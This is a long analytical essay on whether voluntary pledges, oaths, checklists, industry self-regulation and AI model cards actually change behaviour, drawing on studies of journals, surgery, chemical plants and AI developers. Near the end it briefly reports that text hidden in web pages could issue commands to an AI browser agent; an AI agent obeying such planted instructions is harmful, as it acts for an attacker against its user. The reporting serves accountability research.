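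Journals in the Nature group had more success. From May 2013 they required authors in the life sciences to complete a checklist while revising a paper. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019), by a team at the same Edinburgh research centre as the PLOS ONE trial, compares papers from before and after the change. It concentrates on four items:

- whether the scientists assigned animals to groups at random
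- whether they knew which group an animal was in ("blinding" means that they didn't)
- how they chose the sample size
- whether they excluded any animals from the analysis

Before the change, none of 203 papers on animal experiments reported everything relevant on these four items. Afterwards, 31 of 189 (16.4%) did. The figure stayed at about half a percent in similar papers from other publishers, so a general trend in science probably doesn't explain the increase. In the PLOS ONE trial, which measured the same four items, 1.5% of papers without the checklist and 0.9% of papers with it reported them fully.

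Much of the improvement at Nature consisted of admissions that a precaution had not been taken. A paper could meet the standard on blinding by stating that nobody was blinded, and 73 of the 115 later papers that met it did so this way. Such statements let readers treat the results with more suspicion, but they don't make the experiments any better. The share of papers that reported actual blinding also rose, from 4% to 23%. Some of that rise may have come from scientists reporting what they had always done, because a checklist that arrives during revision usually comes too late to change the experiment.

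Hair and colleagues point out that the Nature checklist was part of an organisation-wide policy with substantial involvement by editors, whereas PLOS ONE only sent a request. This is the most likely reason for the different results, but it isn't proven, because papers weren't randomly assigned to the Nature checklist. Nature authors may also have tried harder because a paper under revision at a prestigious journal is valuable to them. Hair and colleagues also cite better evidence for checking, an earlier randomised trial in which using reporting guidelines during peer review significantly improved the final papers.

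### The surgical safety checklist

The most famous successful checklist is the World Health Organization's checklist for surgery. It has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Team members introduce themselves by name, confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and check that the patient has had antibiotics.

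*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser et al., 2009) followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 patients afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with any major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Timely use of antibiotics rose from 56% to 83%.

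Printing a checklist costs almost nothing, but the program at these hospitals required time and attention from many people. Each hospital had a local investigator who led the project with the administration's support. The research team told the local investigators where their hospitals' safety practices fell short, supplied a training video and visited every site. A full-time data collector recorded what happened to patients.

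Ontario later tried the checklist on a much larger scale. The province required hospitals to report publicly on their use of it, and nearly all adopted it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

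Both are before-and-after studies with no randomised control group, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the results. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year to limit this risk, and argue that death rates rarely fall so far so quickly on their own. They could not rule out that staff worked more carefully because they knew about the study.

The researchers' own figures leave the cause of the improvement uncertain. At one hospital, teams completed all six tracked safety steps for 94.1% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 94.2% afterwards, yet the complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The tracked steps can't explain that fall. It may have come from better communication within teams, since the researchers did not measure how well teams held their briefings, or from greater care under observation, or from chance.

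Later evidence only partly supports the idea that the checklist works when a hospital trains its staff and fails when a government merely requires it. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American hospital study in which staff received team training, monitoring and coaching. Deaths did not fall (0.9% before and 1% after), although infections after bowel surgery fell by half. By contrast, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study of all acute hospitals in Scotland, which introduced the checklist as part of a national safety program. Surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. The comparison with other patients makes this stronger evidence than a plain before-and-after study, but the program included other measures,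 so the whole reduction can't be attributed to the checklist.

### What separates the effective cases

| Case | What it asked for | Follow-up by other people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM code | Ethical judgment in general | None | No detectable effect |
| Best honesty oath | One honest number, right away | None | 8.5-point gain in compliance |
| ARRIVE checklist at PLOS ONE | 38 items in a finished paper | One reminder, no checking | One item improved |
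| Nature checklist | Key details in a paper under revision | Editors closely involved | Full reporting rose from 0% to 16.4% |
| Surgical checklist, eight hospitals | 19 spoken checks | Local leaders, training, data collectors | Deaths and complications fell |
| Surgical checklist, Ontario | Spoken checks | Public reports by the hospitals | No significant change |

Specific wording helps but isn't enough, since authors ignored most of the ARRIVE items even though the items are quite specific. Checking compliance isn't always necessary either, since the oaths worked without it.

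How hard it is to do what the document asks may explain more. A participant in the tax game already knew the honest answer and could give it in seconds, at a cost of about 30 cents. The one ARRIVE item that improved was also easy to satisfy. The other items often called for more work, or for steps the scientists should have taken months earlier. A promise that takes very little effort or money to keep can change behavior by itself, if it names a single act and people make it close to the moment of acting. When keeping the promise takes real effort, somebody else probably has to check. This explanation fits most of the six cases, but they differ in many other ways. The Ontario case also shows that a duty to report on one's own compliance may not count as checking.

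The studies also measured different outcomes. The oath experiment measured honesty directly, and the surgical studies counted deaths. The Nature study measured what scientists wrote about their work, which improved far more than the work itself. Similarly, a checklist for AI developers could lead them to report more fully which tests they did not run, with little change in how many they run.

### From individuals to companies

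The oath experiment is the strongest evidence here that an easily made promise can change behavior, but it is also the hardest to apply to a company. Each participant made a promise alone and kept or broke it minutes later. At an AI company, an executive signs a pledge, and months later engineers and managers who may never have read it decide whether a model needs more testing. The executive's discomfort at breaking a promise does not influence them unless the company assigns someone to enforce the pledge.

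In the experiment with future managers, the oath did less to prevent lies that benefited both sides. An optimistic safety report can benefit both the engineer who writes it and the manager who wants to launch, while the people at risk have no part in the decision. If this result carries over, an oath would be least effective in such cases.

The findings apply more directly to individual employees. Sebastian Hafenbrädl, one of the oath researchers, told IESE Insight that oaths may be especially useful where employees report information that is hard to verify, if the oath names the specific behavior. An AI company could ask the person responsible for a safety test to declare, just before a launch decision, "I ran every test on this list on the version we are about to release." The tax experiment gives some reason to expect this to work better than a company-wide promise to be responsible, though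 nobody seems to have tested it where a launch was at stake.

A company's pledge is more like a journal's endorsement of guidelines than an individual's oath, because a whole organisation makes the promise. A journal can endorse the ARRIVE guidelines about as easily as a company can sign a pledge. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* compares papers on anaesthesia, pain relief and animal welfare in journals that support the guidelines with papers in journals that do not. It finds no significant difference in how many items the papers fully reported in 2015, five years after the guidelines appeared. *Two Years Later*, an earlier study of the same guidelines, calls endorsements "meaningless unless the signatories actually intend to implement them". As an example of success, it notes that few papers on animal research had stated a few years earlier that the scientists had ethical approval, but most did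 after editors took action on this one point.

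## Voluntary pledges in other industries and measured outcomes

When American chemical companies made a joint safety pledge in 1989, the law already required them to report their toxic emissions plant by plant, so researchers could later check whether the companies that had pledged polluted less than the others. Few voluntary commitments leave such good records. But companies chose whether to take part, so every study of this kind has to separate the effect of the pledge from other differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't.

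### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created the Responsible Care program in October 1989. Five years earlier, a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member of the association had to adopt the program's ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

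The practices specified what companies should do but set no targets for results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't say by how much. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have satisfied it by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress once a year. The association, whose approach a board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a company for falling short.

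King and Lenox tracked 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a government register of factories' annual chemical releases. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. Large plants and plants in some branches of the industry pollute more regardless of who runs them, so they estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

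The companies in the program were dirtier than average for their size and type of production. Spence's model predicts the opposite for a signal that only careful firms find worth sending. The companies also tended to be larger and better known. Many had joined the association before the program existed and took on the pledge by deciding not to leave.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, after adjusting for size, visibility and starting emissions. King and Lenox then used a stricter method, fixed effects, which compares each company only with itself at other times and so removes any lasting difference between members and non-members. With this method the gap was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate of membership's effect depended entirely on the few companies that joined or left during those years.

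King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the program began. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. The gap was similar in size with fixed effects. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned the attention of activists and regulators toward the companies outside it. If so, it reduced pollution without much changing what its own members did. Membership may also have worked as a "smoke screen" that made it harder for outsiders to tell clean companies from dirty ones.

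The main objection is that members may have differed from nonmembers in ways the data don't capture. King and Lenox mention that members may have reported their emissions more fully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox also studied only one program.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, which could have made the program look successful. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the improvement to other causes, mainly public pressure and more efficient production.

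### What a longer record added

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger extended the record to 2001, with data on 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 companies. They doubted some of the earlier data because King and Lenox had partly relied on plants' reports of their yearly change in output, and a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared plants of similar size, type and previous pollution, and found that those owned by the program's members emitted about 20% more per employee than the others. Members' air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, did fall faster between 1990 and 2000, by 11.8% a year against 2.6% for non-members. But members started from a much higher level, and a dirty plant often has cheap improvements still to make.

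That gap could still have been a selection effect, if companies that found pollution hard to cut were more likely to join. To correct for this, the researchers needed an instrumental variable, something that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying. For companies with several plants, they used the circumstances of the company's other plants. Suppose local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the program then requires less extra work from Dow, because it must do some of the cleanup anyway. But the pressure in New Jersey doesn't by itself clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plants of companies in Dow's position are cleaner than similar plants elsewhere, the program is the likely reason.

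With this correction, the gap shrank from about 20% to between 3% and 5%, too small to distinguish from zero, so selection explained most of the original gap. The program's effect plausibly ranged from 2% less pollution to 12% more, which is a small benefit at best. The program significantly reduced pollution intensity at only about 1% of participating plants.

In the version they published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, the same economists estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The large change between versions is a reason not to rely much on the exact figure, but they found no reduction on average in either version.

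The instrument is valid only if plants of the same company don't share ways to cut pollution, as they would if Dow's engineers copied a New Jersey plant's solution in Louisiana. Such sharing would probably make the program look better than it was, so it can't easily explain why the study found no benefit.

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. Using data on 2,963 plants, the same two economists estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates show a benefit, but its size is very uncertain. An explosion can wreck a company's own plant, so the company has a selfish reason to follow good advice on preventing one. King and Lenox had argued that a program without penalties could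 still spread good practice where the practice is also profitable.

### Adding outside auditors

The association announced in 2002 that outside auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete it by the end of 2007. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied the effect of this requirement using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They estimated the effect by subtracting the change in emissions at other chemical plants after 2005 from the change at members' plants, a method called difference-in-differences. This assumes that emissions in the two groups would have changed in parallel without certification.

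On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. One likely reason is that the standard required a company to have a management system and show progress, but set no level of emissions (Vidovic and colleagues, 2013 draft). Also, by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities that Responsible Care had originally asked for, up from 13% in 1988, and certifying that a company does what the law already requires will not change much.

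Companies also knew from 2002 that auditors were coming. Any that cleaned up before 2005 would have narrowed the difference between the years before and after, so the study may have missed part of the effect.

### ISO 14001

ISO 14001, another program with outside auditors, has a better record. The International Organization for Standardization launched this environmental management standard in 1996. A facility must review its environmental practices, write a plan, assign responsibility and have a way to correct problems. Setting up such a system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, much more than signing a pledge. Auditors return every year. Facilities must commit to polluting less and obeying the law more often, but they can meet the standard without doing either.

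Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air laws, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance. To adjust the comparison between certified and uncertified facilities, they modelled which facilities seek certification, using size, inspections, past violations and neighborhood.

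After statistical adjustment, certification was estimated to reduce the time facilities spent out of compliance by more than seven percentage points, or about 25 days a year. Without the adjustment, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the rest 12.5%, a difference of only four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment, which implies that the facilities that sought certification would otherwise have had worse records than average. This is plausible, since facilities with middling records were the most likely to join, but a reader who doubts the model has little reason to accept the 25-day estimate.

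Potoski and Prakash also assume that a facility's earlier emissions affect its later compliance only by making it more or less likely to seek certification. They defend this by noting that American clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and paperwork, not amounts of pollution, and they report that their results don't depend on the assumption. They had no data on other voluntary programs the facilities had joined, and those programs might explain some of the improvement.

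Better compliance doesn't necessarily mean cleaner air, because a facility can also break the rules by not following the procedures in its permit. In a companion study of more than 3,000 facilities, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than others. But Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, list four studies that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance.

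Responsible Care's certification was modelled on ISO 14001, so the different results need explaining. The Responsible Care study is probably the better test of auditing itself, because the association imposed audits on all its members at once. Facilities sought ISO 14001 certification individually, and managers who volunteer for an expensive audit may already have decided to improve how they run their facilities. Controlling for past violations and inspections can't fully account for a new manager's determination to improve.

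### Promises to regulators

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) studied a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) program in which facilities committed to police themselves. According to the summary in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), facilities that made the commitment had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. But the evidence for both effects was strong only among facilities with clean records. The study found no sign that the commitment made a difference at facilities with poor records.

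*Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when organisations follow through on promises to regulate themselves, using data on facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a history of violations were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on an organisation's own wish to comply but can't replace enforcement.

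Comparing promises under strong and weak surveillance gives better evidence of causation than comparing members with non-members, because all the facilities compared have made the same promise. Some selection bias remains, since regulators decide which facilities to watch, and a facility that promises without being threatened may already have meant to improve.

These results fit the earlier example of a free promise quite well, since a facility that already nearly complies spends less to keep its promise. But surveillance can't be the whole explanation, because if facilities kept their promises only out of fear, those that promised under threat should have done at least as well as the others.

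The ISO 14001 study offers weak evidence against Short and Toffel's finding. When Potoski and Prakash restricted their analysis to facilities with perfect records, the estimated benefit of certification fell from 7.7 points to 6.5. They take this to mean that certification helps poor performers more, but the difference is well within the study's margin of error.

### The Business Roundtable statement

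The pledges discussed so far involved codes, audits or a regulator. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, which represents many of America's largest companies, issued a statement that required none of these. It said a corporation's purpose is to deliver value to all its stakeholders, including workers and communities, not just its shareholders.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation with similar companies that didn't. They found no evidence that signatories treated stakeholders better, before or after signing, and signatories broke environmental and labor laws more often than their peers. The data on violations come from regulators, so they don't depend on what companies report about themselves. But a company with more sites and workers has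 more opportunities to break the law, so the comparison depends on how closely the peers match the signatories in size.

Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*. Signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They also had better environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores when they signed, and signing predicted their later scores.

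The two studies reach different conclusions about whether the companies that signed the statement are better, partly because they measure different things. ESG scores reward policies and disclosures, so a large company with a sustainability department can score well while breaking labor law in its warehouses. Withdrawing from Russia is a real action that costs a company money, but the companies that left may have had less business there or more exposure to American public opinion.

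Neither study gives much reason to think that signing changed signatories' behavior. Raghunandan and Rajgopal saw no improvement afterwards. Dammann and Lawrence found that signatories were already ahead in 2019, which is consistent with a pure selection effect. Rajgopal told Columbia Business School that commitments have little point if nobody can hold a company accountable for them. Rajgopal thinks customer pressure, such as the boycotts of Nike over child labor, is the best remaining option until someone can enforce the commitments.

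### When better outcomes followed

| Commitment | Who checked | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care to 2001 | Companies themselves | Toxic emissions | No reduction, perhaps an increase |
| Responsible Care to 2001 | Companies themselves | Accidents | Fewer, by a very uncertain amount |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors | Toxic emissions | None detected |
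| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Time out of compliance | About 25 fewer days a year |
| EPA self-policing | Regulators | Abnormal toxic releases | Fewer, at facilities with clean records |
| Business Roundtable statement | Nobody | Treatment of stakeholders | None detected |

Auditing alone doesn't explain why some pledges seemed to work and others didn't, since the audited pledges include both a success and a failure. Apart from accident prevention, the apparent successes involved either compliance with a law or a promise to a regulator. In both cases, an official could discover and punish a failure without relying on the pledge. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that ISO 14001 would still work if the law were weaker.

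The American nuclear industry is probably the strongest example of such backing. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by the political scientist Joseph Rees that credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Rees called the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice sent the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The evidence is a case study without a control group, so it can't show how much safer the plants would have become anyway.

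King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs rely on pressure from activist groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and that they evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties. After 2005, Responsible Care arguably had impartial auditors but had them check the wrong thing.

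Specific targets may also help, though the evidence is less clear. Darnall and Sides combined nine studies from 1999 to 2007 that measured objective changes, such as pollution or time out of compliance. *Study* (2008), an article in the trade magazine Environmental Protection, reported their work under a headline saying that voluntary programs fall short of expectations. It also quoted the view that specific and challenging goals lead to better performance. The EPA's 33/50 program set such goals, asking companies to cut certain releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, but researchers still disagree about whether it worked. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues cites studies on both sides.

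A pledge's effect also depends on whether it serves the company's own interests. Responsible Care seems to have prevented accidents, which are expensive for the plant's owner, but not reduced emissions, which mostly harm other people. How well a company keeps a pledge that protects its own property or customers is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat one that protects strangers.

### How AI differs

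Nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study on AI companies today. They studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and they wrote that in many industries such an investigation "would be almost impossible". AI has no public register of harm comparable to the Toxic Release Inventory, and much of what outsiders know about misuse comes from the developers themselves. A developer that looks harder finds more misuse, so it may appear worse than one that doesn't look. King and Lenox worried about a mild version of this problem, but in AI it could make the developers with the least misuse appear to have the most.

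Researchers also have few non-signers to compare with the AI companies that signed. Responsible Care had 130 members among some 1,500 chemical companies in 1990, but most of the leading Western AI developers signed the White House or Seoul commitments within a short time of one another. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this is common in concentrated industries and makes a program's effect hard to identify. Even with a perfect record of harm, researchers would be comparing perhaps a dozen signers with a few unusual holdouts.

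A chemical company controls the valves and filters at its own plants, but most AI misuse depends on what users do once they have access to a model. A developer could keep every promise and still see misuse rise because its model gained users or criminals became more skilled. Researchers would need to know how heavily people used each model, just as King and Lenox needed to know the size of each plant.

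In some respects the AI industry resembles nuclear power more than chemicals. It has few leading companies, and an accident at one could damage them all, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. But government regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so an operator that spent more on safety had little fear of losing customers to one that didn't. An AI company that delays a model for extra tests may lose customers to a rival within weeks.

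## Model cards and ethics checklists in AI practice

Researchers have no register of harm to consult, but they can check what developers wrote in hundreds of thousands of public model cards. A developer who leaves out a model's limitations defeats the purpose of the card. Even if the card is complete, though, the developer might have built and released the model the same way without it.

### What developers write and what they leave out

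*What's documented in AI?*, the best-known count of model cards, covers 74,970 models on Hugging Face, of which 32,111 had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so people who downloaded a model usually had a card to read. The researchers used software to search each card for keywords that mark the standard sections. The data date from October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, so the count is now mostly of historical interest.

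| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers already know how they trained a model, and other engineers want to know too. Testing takes extra work, and an honest list of limitations may put users off. The share of model cards with sections on limitations and evaluation also fell over time.

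Many of the limitations sections contained little more than legal disclaimers. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of these sections included a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production". Across all cards, only 8.1% of the sections on a model's uses discussed misuse or unsuitable uses.

Software generated most of the environmental sections. Of the 639 sections, 542 matched the templates of AutoNLP and AutoTrain, two tools that train a model and fill in part of its card. These sections can still be informative because the tools track carbon emissions automatically, but a developer could publish one without thinking about environmental impact.

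Copying was just as common in the sections on risk. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 450,000 Hugging Face cards from July 2024 and found that 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% copied text word for word from a set of 2,672 cards, so only about 0.6% of all cards had an original risk section. Some copying is reasonable, since a lightly modified model inherits most of its parent's risks, but a copied section can't cover anything the modification changed.

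More recent samples look better, at least for popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 Hugging Face cards and found that about 65% at least mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% bias, compared with more than 90% for technical subjects such as the model's architecture.

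None of this proves that cards have improved since 2022, because the samples and definitions differ. The 2022 keyword search may also have missed sections with unusual names, since Mamirov and colleagues found information about how to use a model under 97 different headings. Most likely, developers of the most popular models now usually mention safety, while most others still don't.

A model card can mention safety without giving useful detail, though. Chae and colleagues criticise sections that warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone tested it or when its safeguards fail. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compares ten cards with 26 sets of ethics guidelines and finds that developers emphasise capabilities and reliability but neglect fairness and users' autonomy. Ten cards is a small sample, but half of them came from a list that earlier studies had praised.

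A useful model card can be short. One for an Nvidia model that detects people in images lists conditions where it may fail: objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and dim light. An engineer who wants to use the model in a car park at night can see at once that it needs more testing. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) cite this as one of the few good descriptions among the 132 documents they rated by hand for *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*.

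### A label that changed little

The same 132 documents provide a rough test of adoption that requires no effort. Hugging Face displays every model's introductory file under the heading "Model Card", whatever the file contains, so developers on the site have adopted model cards whether they meant to or not. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, developers use the term only if they choose to.

Bhat and colleagues compared 50 documents from Hugging Face, 24 from GitHub projects that had chosen to write a model card, 28 from companies, and 30 from GitHub projects that never mentioned model cards. They asked 22 yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it described unsuitable uses of the model.

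On average, the 50 Hugging Face documents contained about as much information as the GitHub documents that did not claim to be model cards. Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. That is surprisingly low compared with the 39% of popular cards in the larger study that had a limitations section, although limitations can be purely technical. Companies and the GitHub projects that had opted in covered more of the questions, but fewer than 10% of all 132 documents described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem or gave measurements of one.

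This looks much more like a selection effect than a treatment effect. Developers who chose to write a model card wrote better ones, while those who received the label automatically wrote what they would have written anyway. The comparison is imperfect because the GitHub projects without cards covered only three kinds of task, while the others covered many. But Hugging Face had also published a template and training materials, which most of its users evidently ignored.

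### The reward for publishing a card

Developers may have a selfish reason to publish a card, if it attracts users. The researchers behind *What's documented in AI?* tested this by adding cards to other people's models:

1. They picked 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. All dated from 2021 or 2022 and had no card, or one of at most 100 words.
2. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. A card took about 40 minutes and averaged just under 600 words.
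3. They posted 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later.
4. They compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. They expressed the figures relative to the model's own earlier average, so that one hugely popular model could not swamp the rest.
5. They made the same comparison for 92 similar models that received no new card, to allow for changes in downloads across the whole site.

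Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for their comparison group. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12%.

The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, but this is hard to accept because the holiday, on November 24, fell within the three weeks after both batches and should have reduced downloads of the comparison models as well. Chance is a simpler explanation, because with only 16 models, a few that happen to become popular can change the average a lot.

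If cards do increase downloads, writing one is worth the small effort for any developer who wants users, so having a card is no better than signing a pledge at distinguishing careful developers from careless ones. The experiment also can't show whether writing a card makes developers more careful, because the developers didn't write the cards it tested. And it measured downloads, not misuse. A clear card might steer a reader away from a dangerous application, or it might bring the model to more people, including some who will abuse it.

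Later studies found an inconsistent association between model cards and popularity. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,909 Hugging Face models and compared the top 10% by downloads with the bottom 80%. The popular models had longer cards with more code examples. Of 18 popular cards the researchers read closely, 12 had a section on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. The comparison doesn't show that longer cards attracted users, because a large, well-staffed team is likely to produce both a popular model and a long card.

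Chae and colleagues, by contrast, found practically no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety and governance terms in its card. The number of terms depended far more on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google contained many, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. The two results are compatible because Chae and colleagues studied 500 models, all very popular, and counted safety terms instead of measuring card length. Users may prefer models with cards that help them run the model, and care much less whether the cards cover the risks.

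Readers seem to use information about risks when it is specific. Rao and colleagues built a tool that drafts a risk report for a model, drawing on the 2,672 cards with original risk sections and on 649 real incidents. The report lists likely uses, the risks of each and ways to reduce them. When 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals were asked to choose between two models for a media industry task, they justified their choices better and decided more cautiously with the tool's reports than with ordinary cards. The choice was hypothetical and the researchers were testing their own tool, but this is the most direct evidence here that documentation can change which model people choose.

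### Transparency scores for companies and agents

Companies that build the largest models spread their disclosures across system cards, technical reports and policies, so researchers score the company instead of a single card. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data to their models' economic effects. The average score was 41, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

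The rise in 2024 is evidence that outside scrutiny can produce disclosure. That year the index team asked companies to submit reports, and those that did disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. This included how they enforced their usage policies and how much computing power they used for their main models.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But the stricter indicators don't explain everything, since under them Amazon lost only 2 points and Anthropic 5, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. AI21 Labs also stopped disclosing the computing power and energy behind its model, which it had reported in 2024.

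The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. In the study of the White House commitments, which include public reporting, forum members ranked highest. The companies that best keep such commitments are therefore not especially open about everything else.

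Scores of this kind depend heavily on what the scorers ask. In the same month, Mamirov and colleagues published ratings of 50 models, for which three language models searched public documents and voted on how fully the documents covered each topic. xAI scored about 80%, among the highest, but in the Foundation Model Transparency Index it scored 14 out of 100, tied with Midjourney for last place. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the weight to safety tests and severe risks, which xAI writes about, whereas the index has many indicators on training data, computing power and how people use the models.

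Even on the more generous scale, the largest gaps were in safety categories. Each model could earn up to 4 points for documenting tests of deceptive behavior, and the 50 models together missed 148 of the 200 available points. Out of the same total, they missed 124 points for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 for child safety.

Disclosure is thinner still for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf by browsing websites, editing files or sending messages. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025:

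- For 25 of the 30, the developer disclosed no internal safety results.
- For 23, there was no information about testing by outsiders.
- Only four had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

Half of the agents came with a published safety framework or similar policy. At most five came with published safety results, so at least ten had a policy but no published results that would let outsiders see how it was applied. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling predicts this pattern, though the companies may have run tests and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, and only four developers sent substantive comments.

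Most of these agents run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer says developers who rely on the model's own card to cover the risks "tick the AI safety box", while much of the danger comes from the tools, memory and permissions they add. For instance, security researchers found that attackers could give commands to Perplexity's Comet browser through text hidden in a web page, and tests of the underlying model alone might not reveal this vulnerability.

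### Models that shipped before their cards

A model card can't guide early users if it arrives weeks after the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and described it as well ahead of its competitors, but published no model card with it. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that a six-page card followed about three weeks later. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, the card didn't mention external testing until Google revised it on April 28, and the revision didn't name the testers.

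Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, gave Fortune two possible explanations for why Google had released a model without publishing its safety test results. Google might not have finished the tests, or it might have finished them and decided to hold back the results until the model left its "preview" stage. Only the first would mean that the company had skipped a precaution. Google said that it had tested the model before release, but outsiders could not verify this.

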